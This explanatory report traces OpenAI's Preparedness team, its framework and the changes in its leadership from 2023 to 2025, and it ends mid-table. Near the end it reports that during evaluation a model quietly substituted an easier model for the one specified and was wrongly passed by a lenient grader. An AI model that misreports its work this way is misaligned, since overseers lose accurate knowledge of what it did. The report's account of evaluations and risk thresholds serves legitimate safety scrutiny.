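# Leadership turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2025

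## What was the Preparedness team set up to do?

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests whether the company's most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023. The team lost its first head in July 2024 and its second in spring 2025, and it had no named head in late December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly advertised the job. OpenAI filled the post in February 2026. Whether the gap mattered depends largely on what work OpenAI had given the team and whether any of that work needed a particular person in charge.

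### The announcement of October 2023

OpenAI announced the team shortly before the UK AI Safety Summit, a meeting on the risks of "frontier" models, meaning models more capable than any then in existence. It chose Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the team. The team was to cover four areas of risk: persuasion aimed at individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model copying itself and keeping itself running without human help.

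The team also had to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which OpenAI promised would explain how it tested models, which protective steps would follow from the results, and who would oversee the process. In an update for the summit, dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) already called the document the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had avoided the label "Responsible Scaling Policy", used by its competitor Anthropic, because a model's abilities can improve sharply with a better algorithm and no increase in scale.

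When OpenAI set up the Preparedness team, it already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to release models above a certain level of capability, and had reviewed GPT-4. It did not review earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, whereas the Preparedness team's responsibilities began while a model was still under development.

OpenAI also ran a contest to identify dangers its own staff had not thought of and to find recruits. It offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries describing an unusual but plausible catastrophic misuse, and it received hundreds of entries. The winning ideas included crashing planes through their radio frequencies and setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, a category OpenAI removed from the framework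 in 2025.

### Between Safety Systems and Superalignment

OpenAI had two other safety groups at the time. Safety Systems, the department that builds safeguards for the company's models, dealt with products already in use. Superalignment, also new in 2023, worked on keeping AI systems much smarter than people in line with human intentions, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that June. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), a talk from that December, Mądry said that Safety Systems worried about people exploiting OpenAI's products and Superalignment about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". He said the new team would cover the remaining concern, "bad people doing bad things with AI".

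Time separates the teams more clearly than that description, which, taken literally, barely distinguishes Preparedness from Safety Systems, since both deal with human wrongdoers. Mądry hinted at this when he added that his team would ask how the powers of bad actors change as AI improves. Axios, in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), also divided the work by time. Safety Systems covered current tools, Superalignment covered far-off ones, and Preparedness, then a team of four, covered the most powerful models as OpenAI developed and introduced them. Preparedness's remit also extended beyond "bad people". A model could copy itself off the company's servers without a human wrongdoer, so the team's work on autonomy overlapped with Superalignment's.

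Mądry described the work as measuring the current level of risk, forecasting how it would change, and designing procedures to protect people from it. He argued that anyone on his team who wanted to report that a risk was not real yet needed a very good basis for saying so, and he thought the field had little science that could provide one. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, the team would check whether the company's models gave people help with hacking or weapons beyond what they could already find online.

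These groups did not stay separate. By December 2025, the Head of Preparedness position was part of Safety Systems, according to the job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described.

### How version 1 of the framework scored a model

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published the 27-page *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the framework. Mądry said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* that he and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, and that the document formalised many things OpenAI already did. The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which a footnote defines as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, or kill or severely harm many people.

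The process starts with tests, or "evaluations". To find out what a model could do in the worst case, the team tests versions without safeguards, including some that OpenAI has trained further for a particular kind of misuse. It repeats the tests before, during and after training. A new round is also due whenever there is a major algorithmic breakthrough or "effective compute" more than doubles. Effective compute is roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods.

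From the results comes a score of low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. The upper three levels, in condensed form, are these:

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example more than twice as fast at key tasks | Finds high-value flaws in well-defended targets and shows how to exploit them with no human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Does this for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
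| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone at all create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering itself when connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
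| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. The document's scorecard was a mock-up, with the letter X in place of percentages.

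After OpenAI adds safeguards, the team repeats the evaluations and scores the model again. If a model scores high or above in any category before safeguards, OpenAI must harden its security to protect the model from theft. OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or below in every category after safeguards, and may continue developing it only if it scores high or below in every category after safeguards.

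Restricting a model to trusted users can count as a safeguard, so a model can be rated "medium" after safeguards without becoming less capable. The rules also allow work that makes a critical model safer.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high. He argued that a company that stops only when a model reaches critical has already built a critical model, which is dangerous even to have. The framework partly addresses this, because its limits also apply when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach a given level. But it then requires OpenAI to have safeguards ready by that point, and development towards it can continue.

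In February 2025, OpenAI still described the "medium or below" rule as current in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, version 2 of the framework replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

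### Who decides

The team's scores go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Mądry wanted it to draw on the whole company, including product, research and safety staff. Under version 1, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair in consultation with the board of directors. Membership rotates yearly, although leadership may reappoint members, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

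The SAG then assesses the case, and its chair forwards it to leadership with a draft of possible next steps, copying in the board and the Preparedness team. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. The board may review that decision, reverse it or order a different course. The background to the board's power was its firing of Altman in November 2023, after which he returned within days. Mowshowitz was glad that directors now had some option short of firing the chief executive.

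OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical model that scores high on persuasion. The Preparedness team includes the score in its monthly report, and the SAG chair accepts the evidence, which puts the release on hold. The team consults colleagues about safeguards and draws up a plan. The SAG and leadership agree to it, and the board does not overturn the decision. The team keeps testing until it finds that the safeguards reduce the risk to medium. An outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model. In a second example, the team discovers a better prompting technique, forecasts a critical cyber risk within six months and asks for urgent treatment. Everyone agrees with the team in both examples, and OpenAI gave no example in which leadership wants to release a model and the team objects.

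Under the written rules, leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Mowshowitz objected that the structure had no veto points. He wanted risky releases to require approval from all four of the team, the SAG, leadership and the board. He compared the structure to the one behind the space shuttle Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but could not stop.

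Changes to the scorecard go through the same procedure as other decisions, so leadership has the final say on both a model's score and its release, subject only to the board. The ban on releasing models that score above medium therefore works as a veto only as far as leadership and the board are willing to accept scores they don't want.

An audience member at Mądry's talk raised a related worry, that a committee made up entirely of OpenAI employees has a built-in bias. Mądry replied that he disliked groupthink too, and that the company was working to build a community of outside testers and auditors. Version 1 provides for independent audits of the scores, at a frequency the SAG sets or when leadership or the board asks for them.

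The board has since acted through a smaller body, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as an advisory committee led by four directors, including Altman, and joined by five of the company's technical and policy experts. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and no longer named Altman as a member (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and the SSC and the full board can together delay a release until OpenAI has addressed their concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May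 2026. The SSC can also require risk mitigations, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring.

### The team's duties, and the missing head

Version 1 makes the Preparedness team responsible by name for five things:

- maintaining the scorecard, which includes designing and running the evaluations and collecting information on misuse
- watching for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk not yet on the list, and making the case for adding them
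- checking that the definitions of the risk levels still suit the latest models, and suggesting changes
- forecasting changes in risk and giving early warning
- sending a monthly report on all of this to the SAG, leadership and the board, with any protective steps it proposes

The team also collects recommendations for safeguards from the rest of the company, coordinates outside audits with the Trustworthy AI group, and can ask the SAG to fast-track its handling of an urgent risk. It manages safety drills to rehearse for fast-moving emergencies. The SAG should call for these drills at least once a year.

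The team has a great deal of work and very little authority. It can measure, warn and propose, but it cannot hold back a model. Its influence comes from its evidence, which everyone further up the chain relies on, and from its monthly report, which reaches the board without going through Altman first.

None of these duties belongs to a head of Preparedness. Version 1 contains several rules about the SAG's chair, including how the chair is appointed and what the chair may decide, but nothing comparable about the person in charge of the Preparedness team. Mądry had used the title twelve days before publication, in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) for a US Senate forum, but OpenAI attached no powers to it in the framework. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention the team at all in its appendix on decision-making.

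Leaving the team without a head would therefore have broken no rule in version 1, as long as somebody ran the evaluations and sent the reports. The post still matters, because someone has to decide which findings deserve a warning and defend them to executives who want to release a product. OpenAI also gave the Head of Preparedness a role outside the framework, as one of the five experts on the SSC when it began in May 2024, but that September the company named only directors as members. The May 2026 framework allows the Head of Preparedness to propose updates to it, along with the general counsel, the Head of Safety Systems and others.

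## Who built the team under Aleksander Mądry, and why was he moved?

Mądry led the Preparedness team from its launch in October 2023 until July 2024. Under him, the team wrote version 1 of the framework, studied whether GPT-4 could help people plan biological attacks, and tested GPT-4o to a deadline that some of OpenAI's safety staff thought was too tight. OpenAI then moved him to research on reasoning, and the company and the press described the move very differently.

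### The first head and his recruits

Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023 from MIT, where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead the AI Policy Forum. IBJ reported that he reasoned that if he wanted to shape AI's effect on society, he might as well go to a company building it.

Three weeks after OpenAI announced the team, the board fired Altman, and Mądry resigned that night. The Information reported that two other senior researchers resigned with him: Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, and Szymon Sidor, who had been at the company for seven years. Mądry returned with Altman five days later. He had therefore sided with Altman, at some risk to his own job, while drafting rules that let the board overrule Altman on safety.

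Tejal Patwardhan and Kevin Liu were among the first members of the team. In his December 2023 talk, Mądry mentioned two recruits by first name, Kevin and Todor, and said he needed more. Todor was Todor Markov, who is listed first with Patwardhan and Liu on the team's study of biological threats. Mądry was also hiring national security experts from outside AI and had opened talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. He wanted people who would look at a set of rules and ask how to be "most ingenious in my evilness".

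OpenAI gave no headcount. Axios counted four people in December 2023, and the author lists of two later papers give a rough idea of how the team changed. The biological-threat study of January 2024 has 13 authors. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering, a skill relevant to the framework's "model autonomy" category. It came out in October 2024, after Mądry's move, and has 12 authors. Only Patwardhan, Liu, Neil Chowdhury and Mądry appear on both lists.

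The two lists are only a rough guide to the team's membership, since either may include people from other teams. The second includes Lilian Weng, a senior safety executive who had by then taken over part of Mądry's job. The lists suggest that about a dozen people worked on any one project, around a smaller core. That is a small group for all the team's duties under version 1.

### The study of biological threats

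Six weeks after publishing version 1, the team released a sample of its work, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The team wanted a "tripwire", a test to warn it when a model made dangerous biological information easier to get than it already was on the internet.

The team recruited 100 people, of whom 50 were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 were "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25.

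Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They built each task around a different biological agent so that nobody could assemble a complete plan from the answers. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours and typically finished in about three. An outside expert with a doctorate in virology, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second expert checked the scores. The team also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

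Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. On two of the tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts who had only the internet. The team saw no clear effect on innovation, speed or perceived difficulty.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the team had set a strict standard. It compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks and two groups, which made fifty comparisons. Because more comparisons make a false positive more likely, the team used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. If it started from the customary 5% and corrected for all fifty, a difference counted as significant only if chance alone would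 produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time. With 25 people on each side, only a very large effect could meet that standard. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if the team had tested nothing else.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive. The team more or less admitted that this is weak evidence of safety. It pointed out that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, but the worse mistake for a tripwire is to miss a real danger.

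They also had no agreed figure for how much extra help would be dangerous, so they could not tell whether a gain of 0.88 points among experts was enough for a medium rating under version 1.

The study also can't show whether experts gain more from GPT-4 than students do. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get round its refusals. The students were also more educated than the team had intended, with a median age of 25. Nobody tested whether any participant could carry out the steps in a laboratory, which OpenAI thought was probably a bigger obstacle than finding the information.

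Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI has since classified ChatGPT agent at that level.

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive. For this one, the team had to run criminal background checks, train everyone, watch the experts in person at a secure site with their phones confiscated, and have specialists grade the answers. In the spring of 2024, the team had about a week to test a new model.

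### The rushed testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply version 1 to a new model. On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. Three people told the paper that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

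These employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought and had set the launch date before anyone knew the results.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave more detail that autumn. One source said that people had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. Sources also said OpenAI chose the launch date to get ahead of Google's developer conference, which was due to start on 14 May. Safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. The tests were not fully finished or verified at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

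OpenAI admitted that it had rushed the tests but denied that this had done any harm. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". In April, he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held rehearsals, lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the SAG that it would have little time to study the results. "We are rethinking our whole way of doing it," he said. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

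The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour. It gave the team a way to keep the newest version off the market without asking executives to cancel an event they had already planned. It also shows how a senior person can help the team, since somebody had to foresee the time pressure and get the executives to agree to a plan weeks ahead. The plan didn't help the SAG, though, which had hardly any time to weigh the team's evidence.

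A more serious dispute is whether the model's persuasion score was right. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), came out on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. It rated the model low in three of the four categories and "borderline medium" in persuasion. Kahn and colleagues' source said that after the launch a safety researcher had found signs that the persuasion score might be high. If so, OpenAI had released a model that exceeded version 1's limit.

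OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's actual risk. In a statement to Axios (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024), it added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely, which confirmed its confidence in the assessment. That is not a strong argument about persuasion, because people might not notice if a chatbot slightly shifted many users' political views.

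The published test is better evidence. The team compared articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each shifted people's opinions on political topics. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but beat them in three of twelve comparisons, just enough to cross the medium threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. In spoken conversation, its effect was about 65% of a human's. These results are far below the "country-wide change agent" that version 1 describes as high. The only source for the claim of a high score is anonymous, and outsiders would need the data from the later tests to judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

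By the Preparedness representative's account, OpenAI followed its rules with almost no margin, while by Kahn and colleagues' account, it launched on a provisional score. In both accounts, Mądry led the team, the launch date did not change, and the executive who could have delayed the launch refused to.

### The move to reasoning research

OpenAI reassigned Mądry within days of the Post's story. The order of events in July 2024 was as follows:

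- On 12 July, the Post published its account of the GPT-4o tests.
- In the week beginning 15 July, OpenAI's leadership told staff that Mądry was changing jobs.
- On Monday 22 July, five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI.
- On Tuesday 23 July, Altman confirmed the move on X, after the press had learned of it.

The Information, which broke the news, wrote in its headline that OpenAI had removed Mądry and called him a "onetime ally" of Altman, but used the milder word "reassigned" in the article. OpenAI had told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told the publication that the new role looked much less prominent than the old one.

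CNBC confirmed the move with its own sources and also used the word "removed". In its story, which NBC Connecticut ran as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, CNBC stressed that the decision came less than a week before the senators' letter. It described the summer as one of mounting safety concerns. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still work on core AI safety.

Altman described the move as something like a promotion. He wrote that Mądry was working on a "very important research project" and that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. A spokesperson repeated that Mądry was taking on a bigger role. Mądry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

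The two accounts agree that the company moved Mądry from Preparedness to research on reasoning, but they differ on whether this was a promotion or a demotion. Reasoning was certainly important to OpenAI, which released a preview of o1, a model built to reason through hard problems, on 12 September, less than two months after the move. Nothing ties Mądry to o1 in particular, but the timing makes it plausible that the company wanted strong researchers in the area. A researcher on an important project can still have less say over the company's decisions than the head of a safety team, so Altman may have been right about the project even if the person who saw the announcement was also right that Mądry lost standing.

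There is some evidence that Mądry continued to work on safety, as OpenAI said he would. He is the last-named author of *MLE-bench*, published that October, although he may have done his part before the move.

### Did the senators' letter have anything to do with it?

Mądry's reassignment and the senators' letter were probably unrelated, although CNBC reported them together. OpenAI moved Mądry before the senators wrote, so the letter could have prompted the move only if the company had known it was coming, and no report says it did. The senators are also unlikely to have been reacting to the reassignment, because OpenAI had announced it only to its own staff.

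The letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), supports the same conclusion. It does not mention Mądry or the Preparedness team. The five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked twelve questions and wanted answers by 13 August. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, and whether it would let US government agencies test its next major model before release. They cited the Post's story on GPT-4o twice, once among the reports that had prompted the letter and once beside a question about letting independent experts test models before release.

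OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and would keep its 20% computing pledge, NDTV reported. Fortune had reported in May that the Superalignment team never received the promised computing power.

The Post's story is a more likely common factor in the letter and the reassignment. It certainly helped prompt the letter, and it may have hastened the reassignment, since it appeared only days earlier and included the Preparedness representative's statement that the team was rethinking how it worked. But a company can take weeks to plan a change of leadership, so the short gap alone doesn't prove that the story affected the reassignment.

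### What is known about the motive

OpenAI has said it moved Mądry to work on the research project and to unify its safety work. The second reason makes some sense. OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May, after both of its leaders resigned, and scattered its members among other teams. That left two of the three safety groups that had existed when Mądry started, and putting Preparedness under executives with wider safety duties would have brought those two closer together.

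A less flattering explanation is that Mądry, or his team, had become an obstacle to product launches. This fits some of the circumstances. Safety staff had just fought for more time on GPT-4o and lost, and Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's leaders, had left in May saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But nobody has reported that Mądry himself opposed the launch or quarrelled with Altman over it. The Preparedness representative told the Post that the team had the full support of top executives, although an employee speaking for the company's safety process would be expected to say so. Mądry had also quit over Altman's firing only eight months before, which makes it less likely that Altman was getting rid of an opponent. Pachocki, who resigned with Mądry that night, had since become chief scientist.

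In April 2025, a former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI, that Mądry's reassignment had been particularly alarming. The former employee thought Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all".

One anonymous former employee made this judgement nine months afterwards, without specifying what power Mądry had. Since his title carried no formal powers, the former employee presumably meant the influence he had through his access to executives, his seat among the experts on the SSC, and perhaps his standing with Altman. The word "only" is harder to accept for July 2024, because John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's work on alignment, and Weng both sat on the SSC with him and were still at the company. Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

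## Who ran the team after Mądry?

Altman replaced Mądry with two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, who he said were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who had been on the team almost from the start, probably managed it day to day. Candela and Weng led the team together for less than four months, because Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela gave up the job around 24 March 2025.

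### Who held which part of the job

Altman's post of 23 July 2024 gave neither executive a title. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024) reported that the two were taking over "in the meanwhile", which sounds temporary, but the words it quoted from Altman set no time limit. Later accounts mention only Candela. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) describes him as taking over from Mądry. OpenAI called him its former Head of Preparedness in the biography it posted with *Careers at the Frontier*, a public conversation with him in July 2025, so he held that title at least by the end of his time leading the team.

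Weng was the more senior of the two. She was vice president of research and safety and had previously headed Safety Systems, according to VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*. Candela had joined Safety Systems to work with "a tiny team" on how people interact with AI. He recalled that a recruiter had praised his humility for accepting a post many levels below others he could have had. He said in July 2025 that he had been at OpenAI for less than a year and a half, so he had been there at most six months when he took over Preparedness. Weng was therefore more likely than Candela to be able to press the team's case with Altman.

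The team apparently moved into Safety Systems at the same time. A LessWrong post from August 2024 on the *GPT-4o System Card* mentioned the move disapprovingly, because its author thought Safety Systems focused on the short term. If the post was right, Altman's "unifying" put a team whose job was to look ahead in a department that dealt with current products.

There is less evidence about Patwardhan's role. The Information reported that she would manage much of the team's work, and Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* attributes this to one person familiar with the matter. By April 2025, Obsolete was citing the same report for the stronger claim that she had begun "managing day-to-day operations".

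OpenAI's credits for its reasoning model o1 fit that division of labour. They list Candela and Weng, with five others, under "Safety Leadership", and Patwardhan among eight "o1 Safety Leads". Patwardhan had graduated from Harvard in 2020. A colleague singled her out for praise when the team launched, in the recruitment post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*.

In the same o1 credits, OpenAI lists Mądry under both "Supporting Leadership" for the reasoning research and "Safety Leadership", which fits its description of his new job.

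### Candela's background

Candela worked in applied machine learning before joining OpenAI. He trained as a telecommunications engineer in Spain, earned a doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and did postdoctoral research at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. At Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, he used machine learning to make ads on the Bing search engine more relevant. He then spent ten years at Facebook, where he built the company-wide Applied Machine Learning team and later led the technical strategy for "Responsible AI". He worked at LinkedIn for two years after that, partly on fairness. He had also advised the Spanish government on AI and served on the board of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group.

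He therefore had much more experience than Mądry of managing engineers at a large company. His biography lists no work on weapons or cybersecurity, so he would have depended on specialists for those parts of the job. In OpenAI's recording, he praises the team for its "very quantitative and scientific approach" to questions that people elsewhere discussed based on "vibes".

### After Weng left

Weng announced in November 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI after almost seven years and that her last day would be 15 November, VOI reported. She had started there in robotics. She wrote that she was ready to do something new. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

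Her departure left Candela as the only head of the team and without his most senior ally in safety. Schulman had left in August, so all three safety specialists on the original SSC had now left the company or changed jobs. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, had resigned in October, and OpenAI had disbanded his team.

Candela probably didn't inherit Weng's authority. In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) listed ten people under "Leadership", including Altman. Only one of them, Johannes Heidecke, had been among the seven safety leaders credited for o1. Candela was one of twenty people under "Safety". Credits are a rough guide to rank, and the two documents use different headings, but Heidecke seems to have been the senior safety executive by then.

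Candela may also have been leaving. He later said he was "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024, about six weeks after Weng left. But he was still working on it in February 2025. Natalie Cone, who runs OpenAI's forum for outside experts, recalled meeting him that month, when he was busy and his team was "always swamped". She said all its work was "on the critical path to releasing our products".

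OpenAI still described the team as a working part of its safety procedures that month. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published ahead of the Paris AI summit, lists "our preparedness team" first among the groups responsible for managing risk and describes its job as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks". It does not name the person in charge.

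### Testing o1 and its successors

During these months, the team mainly tested reasoning models before release. OpenAI credits 17 people with "Preparedness Evaluations" for o1 and lists 13 under "Frontier Evals and Preparedness" for o3-mini. All of the 13 except Patwardhan are also on the o1 list. These lists are the best available evidence of the team's size under Candela, and they point to a stable core of about a dozen people, compared with the four Axios counted in December 2023.

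The o1 credits list Patwardhan, Kevin Liu, Michele Wang and Katy Shi under both reasoning research and safety. This may only mean that the researchers used these four people's tests to track progress. The overlap would have given the testers early knowledge of the model, but it also meant that some of them were assessing a product they had helped to make.

OpenAI rated o1 medium risk overall, which allowed it to release the model under version 1 of the framework. Some readers of the system card noticed that o1 did worse than expected on the Preparedness tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the team had tested an earlier snapshot of the model, which followed instructions less well than the released one. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The explanation was meant to reassure customers, but it implies that the published safety test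 scores understated what the released model could do.

The o3-mini card of 31 January 2025 was clearer on this point. OpenAI said which snapshots it had used and ran nearly all the tests on the final model. The exceptions were outside red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and two persuasion tests with human participants. OpenAI judged that those results still applied to the final model.

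OpenAI also explained in the card how the team's results became a risk rating. The team ran "indicator" evaluations, each linking a range of scores to a possible risk level. The SAG reviewed the results and the levels they implied. If a score reached or seemed likely to reach a threshold, the SAG studied the data further before deciding whether the model had reached that risk level.

The SAG rated o3-mini medium for persuasion, CBRN and model autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy. The SAG gave the model the same ratings before and after safeguards, "to err on the side of caution".

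The team couldn't simply run a program and report the score. In one autonomy test, for example, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. It scored 0%, but OpenAI suspected this was largely because the model kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist, even after repeated correction. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have done the engineering.

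The other test set practical tasks, such as getting a particular AI model running on a server. Its automatic grader was too lenient, passing several attempts that human readers found were missing major parts. In some, the model had substituted an easier model for the one in the instructions without disclosing it. OpenAI did not count these as passes. Someone had to catch both kinds of error, and OpenAI still warned that all its results were only a lower bound on what a model could do.

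GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the last major model for which OpenAI published a scorecard during Candela's time. The *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

### The tests the team published

Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released four tests that members of the team had helped build, all about programming or AI research.

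OpenAI released **SWE-bench Verified** on 13 August 2024, three weeks after the change of leadership. The original SWE-bench, built by outside researchers, gives a model a real bug in open-source software to fix and checks the fix with hidden tests. OpenAI used it to track the medium level of model autonomy, but found that some tasks were impossible, which made models look weaker than they were (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The company had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, threw out 68.3% and kept 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new version.

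That correction mattered for safety because a test that underestimates a model can let a dangerous one through. The new version became a standard measure across the industry, but OpenAI dropped it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reason was growing contamination, meaning that models had already seen the problems in training.

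**MLE-bench** followed in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Chan and colleagues gave each AI agent up to 24 hours per competition. The best agent, using o1-preview, reached at least bronze-medal level in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts. Between May and August 2024, the researchers recorded the human results used for comparison, so the work began under Mądry. They noted that Kaggle supplies clean data and a clear goal, while real AI research often requires finding the right data and goal.

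**SWE-Lancer**, from February 2025, measures whether models can do paid freelance programming. It uses more than 1,400 real jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The leading models of the time could not complete most of them, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which describes a similar but cheaper test.

*PaperBench* came out in April 2025, but most of the work must date from Candela's time. It tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) split the task into 8,316 requirements that a grader can mark as met or not. Working these out with each paper's authors took several weeks per paper. The best agent, built on a model from Anthropic, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after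 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The table shows which authors also appear under a Preparedness heading in OpenAI's credits for o1 or o3-mini.

| Test | Number of authors | Preparedness staff among them |
|---|---|---|
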